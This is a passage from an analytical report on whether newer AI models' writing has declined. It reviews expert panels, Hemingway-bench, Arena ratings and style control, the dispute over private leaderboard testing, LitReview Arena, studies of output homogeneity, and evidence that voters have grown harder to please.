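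The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence that the choice of readers affects the result, because both groups judged the same pairs. Experts and general readers differed by about 30 percentage points on the quality of the prompted models' texts. The gap may persist when both texts come from AI, as they would in a test for erosion. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found indirect evidence that experts and crowds value different things in such pairs.

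### Can experts be wrong together?

Experts may agree closely because they share a skill or because they share a taste, and κ can't distinguish the two. All 28 experts in the copyrighted-books experiment came from American writing programmes and judged their peers' work. They may have favoured the kind of prose those programmes teach. A developer can check for this by adding a second panel with a different background, such as editors of popular fiction, and seeing whether it prefers the same version.

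Experts may also recognise AI prose and mark it down. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every text through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text was written by AI. It flagged 97% of the prompted models' texts, 3% of the fine-tuned models' texts and none of the human ones. Among the prompted texts, the odds that an expert would choose a text for quality were about one-seventh as high at the highest detection score as at the lowest. General readers did not mark down texts with higher scores.

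Three stylistic features, including cliché density, accounted for about a quarter of the experts' penalty. The rest may come from faults those features don't capture, or from prejudice against anything that sounds like a chatbot.

When two versions of a model are compared, both texts come from AI, so most of this prejudice should cancel out unless readers know one version's style better. Experts who have used the old model for a year may be tired of the phrases it overuses and find the new one fresh, which would hide a decline. After each batch, the developer can ask readers to guess which texts came from the newer version. If the guesses are no better than chance, the readers probably didn't recognise the versions.

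Disagreement among experts can also hide a decline. Suppose half the experts prefer the old version in 80% of pairs and the other half prefer the new one just as often. The overall result is 50–50, even though half the experts see a serious loss. The developer should therefore report each expert's preference rate as well as the average.

Taking part may change the experts. In interviews afterwards, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the writers became less confident in their own taste after learning they had preferred AI writing. A developer who plans to use the same panel for several releases should wait until the last comparison is done before telling its members the results.

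Variety and coherence are harder to test this way. To compare variety, the developer would have to show readers sets of five or ten stories rather than single stories. Testing coherence over a whole book would require much more reading than the copyrighted-books experiment, whose excerpts were no longer than 450 words. At 250 words a minute, reading two novels of 50,000 words takes almost seven hours, so 194 comparisons would take about 1,300 hours.

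### Hemingway-bench

Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* leaderboard is the largest continuing test of this kind among those covered here. Its first edition used more than 5,000 blind comparisons by professional writers. The writers rated each response overall and on eight qualities, including creativity, coherence and verbosity, and explained their choices. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places.

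Surge AI's description of its method omits the number of judges, the number of readers per pair and any measure of agreement. The company sells expert evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in the results. But unlike many vendors, it publishes some of the paired texts with the judges' explanations, so outsiders can check a few of the verdicts.

In some explanations, judges noted errors that are easy to miss without reading slowly. For example, in a speech thanking a school for gift cards, one model described "Grocery and gas" as "two little words", and the judge pointed out that there are three.

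Other explanations are less convincing. One prompt asked for an understated story about a man who helps a neighbour look for a cat that may not exist. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's story to Gemini 3 Flash's and criticised the Gemini story for familiar devices such as a ginger cat and a lonely old woman, but the winning story also has an orange cat and an old woman living alone. It ends by stating its moral, "Some things, he had come to understand, were not meant to be found", although the prompt asked for much to be left unsaid. The judge's overall preference is defensible, but the judge didn't mention this lapse. A single expert's reasons are useful evidence about a text, but they also need scrutiny.

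### Old models against new ones

Expert comparisons of successive model versions are rare. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) concludes that companies release models faster than anyone produces comparable measurements of their behaviour, and calls for tests on matched tasks. Businesses do run informal comparisons. In *We Tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Writing and Editing*, the publisher Every describes using a blind "taste test" to help decide whether a new model is worth switching to.

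Nik Khah and Bahreini generated 1,400 very short stories for their study of judge models, using models from every stage of training, including the base models. Experts could compare these stories directly.

Two versions can be compared indirectly by judging each against the same human texts, but this is inefficient. If experts prefer the old version to the new one 60–40, and both are about as good as the human writers, the old version would beat the human texts about 55% of the time and the new one about 45%. Detecting that difference takes about 390 comparisons for each version, and the total is four times what a direct test needs.

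Hemingway-bench comes closest to filling the gap, because it rates many successive versions on one scale. The table uses the November 2026 ratings from Surge AI's benchmarks page, which is headed *DAYJOB*. The last column gives the newer version's expected win rate against the older one, calculated with the standard Elo formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the newer version's rating minus the older one's.

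| Older and newer version | Ratings | Expected win rate of the newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 954 and 985 | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 985 and 1,035 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,035 and 1,057 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | 1,045 and 1,038 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 1,110 and 1,095 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash | 1,105 and 1,093 | 48% |

Each rating has a margin of error of roughly 15 to 25 points, so the three small drops could easily be chance. The steady rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to be chance, and it supports OpenAI's claim to have improved its models' writing. The improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is less clear, because the chat version of GPT-5.2 is rated 994, slightly above GPT-5.4. The leaderboard includes no OpenAI model older than GPT-5.2, so we can't use it to check Altman's admission that GPT-4.5 wrote better.

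Ratings are comparable only within one edition of the leaderboard. In April 2026, Surge AI's *Leaderboards* rated GPT-5.2 at 990 and Gemini 3 Flash at 1,088. By November both ratings had dropped by 36 points, leaving the gap at 98. They probably dropped because stronger models had joined the ranking, a problem Epoch AI also described for the Mazur story benchmark.

A single rating for creative, business and everyday writing can also hide a loss in one of them. If a new version's emails improved but its stories became more overwritten, its rating might not change.

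Another of Surge AI's leaderboards, Antidote, does show clear declines. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals judge answers to everyday questions and are supposed to check every citation and run any code. Claude Fable 5.1 is rated 1,065, compared with 1,099 for Fable 5, which implies that experts would prefer the older version about 55% of the time. Qwen 3.8 Max is 66 points below Qwen 3.7 Max, which implies that they would prefer the older version about 59% of the time. Most other new versions there did about as well as their predecessors or better.

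With the same upgrade, Claude Fable's score rose from 11.2% to 31.2% on Surge AI's test of long healthcare tasks and from 18.3% to 36.5% on its finance test. A developer who looked only at these scores would have seen a large improvement and missed that experts preferred the older model's everyday answers.

Erosion would produce this pattern, but the ratings can't establish that erosion occurred. They measure default behaviour, they don't show which quality the experts missed, and Surge AI doesn't report how often the two versions were compared directly. Experts would need to compare Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on the same prompts, then repeat the comparison after someone had tried seriously to get the newer model to answer like the older one.

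## What can human preference arenas show about long outputs?

An arena takes votes from anyone who visits, so it can collect millions, while an expert panel may supply a few hundred verdicts. The best-known arena for language models opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad.

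### From votes to ratings

A raw win rate would overstate the strength of a model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each AI model a rating, choosing the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The higher-rated model's predicted win rate follows the same formula as in Elo ratings, 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the gap between the two models' ratings. A gap of 40 points implies that the higher-rated model should win about 55.7% of the votes, a gap of 100 implies 64%, and a gap of 400 implies 91%.

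Ratings make it possible to compare two models that voters never compared directly. If *A* beats *B* in 60% of votes and *B* beats *C* in 60%, each rating gap is about 70 points, and the rating model predicts that *A* would beat *C* 69% of the time. That prediction can be wrong if voters like *A* and *C* for different reasons.

Votes determine only the gaps between ratings. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change any predicted vote, so if every model's prose got worse by the same amount, the ratings would not change. Older models in the ranking make such a decline easier to detect. But a retired model can't receive new votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), so its comparison with newer models may depend on votes involving a chain of models in between.

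For a model that wins about half its votes, the 95% margin of error is roughly 680/√*n* points, where *n* is the number of votes. That gives 22 points for 1,000 votes and 9 points for 5,600.

### Who leads in creative writing, and where is GPT-4.5?

On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked 425 models on creative writing, using 1,508,322 votes. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) came first with a score of 1,525, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521 and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,518 each. A 4-point lead implies that voters would choose Fable 5.2 over Argon 50.6% of the time. Two days earlier, Arena had put the lead at 9 points.

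Such small gaps mean little. On 3 March 2026, Arena gave the leader a score of 1,487 ± 18 based on 1,144 votes and the runner-up 1,484 ± 9 based on 5,602. By the formula above, each model would need about 58,000 votes to reduce the margin of error on this 3-point gap to 4 points.

The older models are more relevant to erosion. When GPT-4.5 joined the arena in early 2025, it ranked first in creative writing, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*. By November 2026 it was 71st. GPT-4.5 itself had not got worse, since other models had simply overtaken it. But several of OpenAI's own later models had not:

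| OpenAI model | Rank in creative writing |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | 145 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 163 |

The ranks support Altman's admission that GPT-4.5 wrote better than GPT-5.2. They also give some support to Wilkins's claim that GPT-5.2 was worse than its immediate predecessor, which Altman had not said. They don't show how large the declines were, because dozens of models can have ratings within a few points of each other. An OpenAI model once ranked first, but none, including the newest, is in the top 15.

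Claude's ratings show a smaller dip. Opus 4.6 has 1,498 and Opus 4.7 has 1,489, both at the "High" setting. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 joined the text ranking in the summer but are outside the top 15, so their ratings are at most 1,482. These ratings imply that voters would prefer Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 at least 52% of the time, which slightly supports the critic at AI Central. Opus 5.5 then reached 1,518. Fable 5.1 is 9 points below Fable 5 and was also slightly lower on Surge AI's expert leaderboard. Each of these drops could be due to chance or different settings, but it is mildly suspicious that the public and the experts both slightly favored the older models.

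Arena rankings can also provide evidence against a complaint that a model has become worse. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by the research group that started the platform, compared two versions of GPT-4 because users suspected that the June 2023 update had made it worse. In the current creative-writing ranking, the June version is 290th and the March version is 302nd, so this category shows no sign of a loss.

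These results mostly concern default behaviour, so they can't show that a model has lost an ability. The creative writing category is also approximate, because a language model decides which requests belong in it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a test in which about 12% of the requests that model put in the category did not belong there, according to the majority view of several models.

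Still, a public score shows the decline from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5.2 did not. Such a decline counts as erosion only for developers who don't use that score. Arena released the full history of its rankings in April 2026, so anyone can now check when the gap appeared.

### What voters reward besides quality

Voters tend to favour long answers with plenty of formatting. To separate this effect from the rest, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each vote, the length feature is

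(length of *A* − length of *B*) / (length of *A* + length of *B*)

The division makes the difference proportional, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, while an answer of 40 tokens counts as twice as long as one of 20. The calculation then estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and rates each model with that effect removed. LMSYS calls the method *style control*.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains the equivalent of 43 rating points and would win 56% of votes against an equally good answer. The same increase in lists would add about 5 points. When length was left out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so lists had seemed important mainly because long answers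 contain more of them.

The adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th in the overall ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

If a new version's ordinary rating rises while its style-controlled rating falls, it may be winning votes by padding its answers. But style control can also unfairly lower the rating of a model whose stories are longer because more happens in them. LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't separate length from quality that comes with length.

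Style control also covers only what a program can easily count. The original version has no feature for sentiment, so a model that wins votes by being cheerful or flattering keeps them. It has no feature for metaphors either, so it cannot distinguish an overwritten story from a restrained one of the same length. If general readers prefer the overwritten one, that preference raises the model's rating.

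Arena has since found other biases. In 2026 it began to turn some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena now estimates and removes both effects.

### The dispute over private testing

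A company can also improve its rating by choosing which version of a model to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data covering 2 million votes and found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions at once and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

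Picking the best of many results inflates a rating because each result includes some luck. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points. If a company tested 50 equally good versions, the luckiest would on average score about 14 points above its true rating. In its response, Arena gives a similar figure of about 11 points for 50 tests of 3,000 votes each, and adds that the advantage disappears as new votes come in after release.

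Singh and colleagues reported a much larger effect in a simulation. They give the gain as about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for 10 versions in another. Luck alone can't produce gains that large at normal numbers of votes, so the simulated versions must have differed in strength. Arena objects that the researchers chose the size of those differences arbitrarily.

They also ran a real test, entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, and it is right that the difference was noise. A difference that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But a company that publishes only the higher of two such scores still gains about 6 points on average.

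For erosion, the more serious problem is the part of the gain that comes from real differences between versions rather than luck. If the versions differ, a company that tests 27 of them and releases the winner is selecting for whatever voters like, including length and cheerfulness. This is the best-of-*n* method Gao and colleagues studied, with voters in place of the small reward model. New votes won't correct the result, because the new voters have the same tastes. Arena, however, considers it a good thing that votes help companies find their best model.

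A company can go further and train a version to win votes. Willison quotes the platform's April 2025 statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human preference. Votes on such a version are weak evidence about the model that customers get.

Training on arena data may have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test of arena-style requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that a judge model scored this test, so the result shows that training can improve a model's scores from a judge on these requests, but human voters might not have agreed with the judge.

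Arena changed some of its rules after the dispute. Since September 2025, it has marked scores from private testing as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after release.

### An arena for literature reviews

Arena's visitors choose their own requests, and few are likely to ask for something that takes an hour to read. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an arena for longer work. They took topics from widely cited survey papers on AI, asked nine AI systems to write a literature review on each topic, and included drafts by people as a tenth competitor.

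The voters were 105 researchers who had written AI papers. They compared pairs of drafts in a field they knew, without being told who or what had written them, and could look up the cited papers. They answered separate questions about the range of literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness as a starting point. For each question, they could choose either draft, a tie or "both bad", and had to explain their choice in writing. Zhao and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgments.

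They then gave 500 of the comparisons to a judge model, Qwen3-235B. The table shows the ratings for overall usefulness.

| | Experts | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafts | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1,117 | 1,370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3-235B | 836 | 923 |
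| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts ranked the human drafts first on every question. The ratings imply that experts would prefer the human draft to GPT-5.2's only 54% of the time on support for claims, but 71% on the range of literature, 74% on structure and 81% on research suggestions. GPT-5.2 was therefore weakest, relative to people, on the qualities that depend on the whole document.

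The order of the systems is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. AI drafts won 208 of 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts, or 23%. If all nine systems had been compared with human drafts equally often, the experts' ratings would imply a win rate of about 5%. Either most of these comparisons involved the strongest systems, or the ratings exaggerate the gaps.

The judge's ratings are even less plausible as measurements. Taken literally, a gap of 2,180 points means that a human draft would beat a GPT-5.2 draft about once in 280,000 comparisons, and 500 comparisons are too few to estimate a rate that low. Ratings spread this far apart when one side wins almost every time. Still, the judge clearly preferred the AI drafts, and moved the human drafts from first place to eighth.

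Zhao and colleagues conclude that uncalibrated judges are unreliable for this kind of work. That is true for comparisons between people and models, but their judge did better at comparing models with each other. Without the human drafts, its ranking matches the experts' except for two swaps between neighbouring systems. Both swaps favour a Qwen system, as one might expect from a Qwen judge. Detecting erosion requires comparing two AI systems. This judge could apparently do that quite well when the systems were far apart in quality, but two successive versions of one model would usually be much closer.

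The failure was also partly specific to this judge. The correlation between the judge's ranking and the experts' was 0.47 for Qwen3-235B, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Zhao and colleagues then gave the judges examples of expert verdicts on similar drafts, plus research suggestions from human drafts, and the three correlations rose to 0.79, 0.95 and 0.98. Some of this gain may have come from the judges learning to recognise and favour human drafts, which would not help them compare two versions of a model.

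Two experts agreed 86% of the time on overall usefulness, but only 64% on structure and 56% on research suggestions. Two judge models agreed about 74% of the time on both of these qualities. The experts' verdict on which draft is more useful is therefore well supported, but their reasons for it are less certain.

### Do voters read to the end?

Reading time limits any arena for long texts. The plain language models in LitReview Arena used an average of about 8,100 tokens per review, so their drafts can't have averaged much more than 6,000 words. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 5,500 tokens, enough for roughly 4,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading two 4,000-word drafts takes 32 minutes, and 3,000 such comparisons would take 1,600 hours. Zhao and colleagues do not report how long their experts spent.

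They required written reasons, which makes skimming harder. A public arena has no such safeguard. Suppose a new version of a model writes stories that get much worse in the last third. Voters who read that far prefer the old version 80% of the time, while the others see no difference and split evenly.

| Voters who finish both stories | Old version's win rate | Gap in rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 241 points |
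| 50% | 65% | 108 points |
| 10% | 53% | 21 points |
| 2% | 50.6% | 4 points |

If only one voter in fifty finishes reading a long output, a severe loss of coherence would produce a rating gap about as small as the 4-point gap at the top of Arena's ranking. More votes would eventually reveal the loss, but only if the new version's opening pages aren't better by enough to offset it. Companies that train or select models on such votes would also have a reason to improve the openings first.

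An arena could record how far each voter scrolls and how long they take to vote, then report a separate rating from voters who had time to read both texts. These voters may have different tastes from the rest, so their rating could differ from the overall one for reasons other than coherence.

In SciArena, the predecessor of LitReview Arena, voters compare answers to a wider range of scientific questions. Neither arena has voters read book-length text. For longer tasks, Arena itself now relies partly on user behavior. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, records signals such as whether a user downloads a file or asks for another attempt. A download is some evidence that a report looked useful, but people download many reports they never read.

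### One pair at a time

Even a voter who reads every word sees only one answer from each model. Let π(*y*) be the probability that a model gives answer *y* to a request, and let *w*(*y*) be the share of voters who would choose that answer over a rival's. The model's win rate on the request is

*W* = Σ π(*y*) · *w*(*y*)

*W* is an average over single answers, so variety does not raise it. Always giving the answer with the highest *w*(*y*) maximizes *W*.

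Suppose a model writes three stories equally often, and they beat a rival's story 60%, 58% and 56% of the time. Its overall win rate is 58%, which puts it 56 points above the rival. If training removes the second and third stories, the win rate rises to 60% and the lead grows by 14 points to 70, even though the model now writes only one of its three stories.

A thousand people can each reasonably vote for the same story about a lighthouse keeper. A regular visitor who grows tired of lighthouses might start to vote against them, but this would only weakly correct for the repetition, because the models' names are hidden and one visitor's votes count for little among thousands of others.

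Choosing the better of two answers would not reveal a habit that both models share. In Hamilton and Mimno's sample, about half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse. If that rate held for both models in a comparison, both stories would mention one in about a quarter of the pairs. The voter could see the repetition but could record it only by marking both answers as bad, which Arena's ratings count as a tie. A rising share of such votes could reveal a fault shared by all the models, though it could also mean that voters have become harder to please.

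As with an expert panel, the solution is to have people compare sets of answers, so that a model would lose votes for repeating itself across answers. Bradley–Terry ratings work just as well for sets. With five answers in a set, each vote would take five times as much reading, so the method suits poems and short stories better than reports. For longer texts, Arena could group similar requests, such as all those that ask only for "a story", and apply diversity metrics to the answers it already collects.

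## Are newer models worse, or have readers become harder to please?

Jared Friedman of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in new companies, makes the strongest claim of a decline. In *Requests for Startups*, a list of ideas the firm would like to fund in winter 2027, he writes that language models have "actually gotten worse at writing" as they got better at code and maths. He says current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025 because the rewards that make a model good at code also flatten its voice.

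Friedman offers no measurements, and he has an interest in the claim because he is telling founders that the big AI companies have left a gap in the market, which Y Combinator would fund them to fill. Even if writing has got worse, he could be wrong about the reason.

The rival explanation is that readers have changed. A phrase that seemed lively at first can irritate the hundredth time, and someone who has used a better model may reject answers that used to be good enough. Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, quotes Friedman's claim and also describes how her own standards changed. In June she put off a spreadsheet project when a new Claude model became unavailable, because she "couldn't bear going back" to an older one. By November she guessed that more than 20 models were better than the one she had waited for.

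Automated metrics such as word counts aren't affected by readers getting tired of certain words, so they can show whether the models have changed. Fogarty reports a count by a company called Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT and found "I'd" in a growing share of the answers. So people who think ChatGPT talks about itself more are probably right. But the count can't show that the newer answers are worse, and most of the trends below have the same limitation.

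### Are different companies' models becoming more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, collected answers from 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. Some prompts asked for original and unexpected uses for ten objects, such as a shoe or a hammer, and the rest were the 100 everyday requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. They sorted the models into nine groups by release date, then measured the embedding distance between answers from different companies' models in the same group.

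On the originality task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times, varying which model represented each company, and both trends were downward every time.

These distances are between companies, so they can't show that any one model has become less varied. Suppose that in 2023 each company's model always suggested the same use for a brick, and no two companies' models suggested the same one. Suppose that in 2026 every model picks at random from the same ten uses. Two companies' answers would match 10% of the time instead of never, although each model had become far more varied. Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they could not measure how much a model's answers to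 the same prompt vary.

Patel and colleagues also treated each model's whole list of uses as one text. If newer models write longer lists, the lists may overlap more for that reason alone, and the researchers say response length still needs to be checked. The evidence therefore supports the claim that different companies' models increasingly give similar answers when asked to be original, but not the researchers' conclusion that models are becoming less creative.

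Readers could still tire of AI writing sooner if every company's model has the same habits, because they would see those habits more often and couldn't avoid them by switching products.

### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured similarity without embeddings by asking 105 models for single words. It used 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and each model normally answered each one eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

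Parikh scores each answer by its *surprisal*, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the other models' answers that match it. An answer that matches half of them scores 1 bit, one that matches a quarter scores 2 bits, and "oak" scores about 0.07. A small correction keeps the score finite when no other model gave the same answer. A model's score is the average over all its answers, so a low score means it mostly gives the same answers as the other models. Scores range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

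| Family | Earlier score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5) | 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) | 1.13 (3.6 Flash) |
| Grok | 1.82 (4.20) | 1.17 (4.5), 1.20 (4.7) |
| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5 72B) | 1.20 to 1.57 (Qwen 3 releases) |
| DeepSeek | 1.61 (V3-0324) | 3.23 (V3.2), 1.81 (V4 Pro) |
| Claude | 2.29 (3 Haiku) | 1.00 (Opus 4.5), 1.98 (Sonnet 5.5) |

Four of the six families became more conventional. DeepSeek's scores moved up and down. Claude's fell and then partly recovered, with Fable 5 at 1.76 and Opus 5 at 1.67, but dropped back to 1.30 for Fable 5.1 and 1.35 for Opus 5.5.

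Across all six families, scores tended to fall with each release (rank correlation −0.27). But some families released large models first and smaller ones later, as the table shows for Gemini. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Parikh therefore reports a decline in four families and no general trend.

An old model might look original only because most of the other models are recent and share newer habits. Parikh checked this by scoring every model against equal numbers of models from three periods, and the ranking hardly changed.

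Reasoning is harder to rule out as a cause. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 2.10 with it off and 1.54 at the default setting. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did not reason before answering, so part of the difference between them and recent models may come from the reasoning setting rather than a lost ability.

The study also compares the models' answers with those of American students from around 2004, before chatbots. Researchers had asked the students to list members of various categories, and Parikh used the first item on each list. In 18 of 20 categories, the most common answer had a larger share among the models, averaging 69% compared with 36% among the students. Only 31% of the students listed oak first. The tasks differed because the students were writing lists, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

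All of this concerns which word a model picks. A model that always names an oak might still write a good story about one.

### Does training for code cause the sameness?

Parikh's data are also relevant to Friedman's explanation. Parikh gave the prompts to open models saved after each stage of training. OLMo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters, scored 5.88 as a base model, 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.18 after preference training and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. Part of the first drop comes simply from the model learning to answer questions. But if rewards were the main cause of the sameness, reinforcement learning should have had a larger effect. It also made little difference in the other two open training pipelines, and in one of them the model moved slightly away from the common answers.

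The DeepSeek scores are evidence against an unavoidable, structural decline. V3.2 scored twice as high as V3-0324, even though both descend from the same base model and V3.2 had a new reinforcement learning recipe. Much of the difference came from V3.2 sampling more widely, since the gap narrowed when both models gave their most probable answers. The developer's choices after pretraining made V3.2 much less conventional than V3-0324.

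These results don't rule out code training as a cause of flatter prose, because one-word answers are too short to show a writing voice. Reward training left LongWriter-Zero with stock openings and padded passages, although its rewards were for writing rather than code. To test Friedman's explanation, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with rewards for code and one without, and have skilled readers compare their prose.

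### Grammar and vocabulary

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, come closer to measuring style. They had older and newer models write opening paragraphs for New York Times stories, then parsed the sentences with a detailed computer grammar of English. They used entropy, the measure behind the effective number of plots, to calculate how evenly each model's text was spread over grammatical constructions and over *lexical types*, which are narrow classes of words, such as verbs that can introduce a reported statement.

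The newer models' writing was less varied on both measures, and the drop was larger for lexical types. The newspaper's paragraphs hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Readers could easily notice the difference in sentence length. About a third of the newspaper's sentences and 35% to 39% of the older models' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with only 1% to 4% of the newer models' sentences.

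However, the older models were all base models and the newer ones were all tuned, so the study can't separate the effect of time from that of tuning. The two groups also had different prompts. The base models continued a text, while the tuned models were told to act as professional journalists and write a paragraph of two or three sentences, which may have encouraged long sentences. The study labels the newer group "2025", but it includes GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both released in 2024. Friedman remembers that period as a better one, so a decline up to then isn't evidence for his claim.

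Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, made a fairer comparison by giving the same prompts to two generations of tuned models, six mostly from 2024 and six mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model wrote about 1,000 texts across four topics, including maths anxiety and health misinformation. The newer models used more distinct words.

They also wrote much more. On health misinformation, GPT-5.4 Mini produced 1.26 million words and GPT-3.5 produced 0.30 million. Vocabulary grows with roughly the square root of a text's length, so a writer whose habits stayed the same would use about twice as many different words in a text 4.2 times as long. Rudnicka and Juzek acknowledge that their vocabulary figures largely reflect length. The figures are therefore weak evidence about richness of vocabulary, and they don't contradict the study of news paragraphs, which measured classes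 of words.

Their analysis of style is more informative. They compared how often each model used the 150 most common words in its texts on health misinformation, and the main pattern in the data separated the two generations almost perfectly. The only exception was Mistral Nemo, which was grouped with the newer models but dates from mid-2024. The older models used formal words such as "individuals", "professionals" and "promote" more often, while the newer ones made more use of "because", "truth", "real" and "but". Contractions such as "don't" were about 32 times as common in the newer models, or about nine times as common with Claude Haiku 4.5 excluded.

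By this measure, the newer models sound less formal, which fits poorly with Friedman's description of them as more robotic. But readers can also tire of a chatty manner, and essays on health misinformation are a narrow sample.

*CreativityPrism* (2025) reports that newer models tended to score higher on a combination of automated measures of quality, novelty and diversity. The paper suggests caution because some of the novelty metrics favour text unlike what already exists. A model trained on more recent material could therefore score higher without being more inventive.

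Together, the four trend studies and *CreativityPrism* show that models' habits have changed and that some answers have become more alike. None of them includes a human comparison of prose from old and new models.

### Voters who became harder to please

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, published in November 2026, tests the rival explanation by examining whether people become harsher towards models that have not changed. The researchers analysed the 1,260,967 blind votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024 in which both models were fixed, covering 2,231 pairs. A model was fixed either because the company offered a dated version that it promised not to alter or because the parameters were public.

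Let *q*_A and *q*_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and let *r* be the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter marks both as bad when

max(*q*_A, *q*_B) < *r*

and otherwise picks the better one if there is a clear difference. When the models are fixed, a rise in "both are bad" votes suggests either that *r* has risen or that voters notice more faults.

The share of these votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare the two years directly. The share rose in all fourteen, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

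Over the seven months of 2024 votes, the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that named a winner, with no upward or downward trend. The 95% confidence interval for the total change over that period is −1.9 to +1.9 points. The stronger model's share did fall during 2023, when there were few votes, so there is good evidence of stable preferences only for 2024.

The researchers then tried to explain the rise in other ways.

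| Votes included | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| All fixed pairs | 1.71 points |
| Adjusted for the type of prompt and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English requests only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Pairs with votes over at least six months | 1.10 |
| Within periods between changes to the website | 1.03 to 2.61 |
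| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair | 2.30 |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Every row shows the rise, but its size varies by a factor of more than two, so the direction is much better established than the rate. The last three rows show that a change in who votes only partly explains it. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, presumably because they had already used better models elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that standards change slowly.

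Meanwhile, the models on the platform improved greatly. The researchers estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons at the start and 20.6% at the end, so their standards had risen about as fast as the models' quality.

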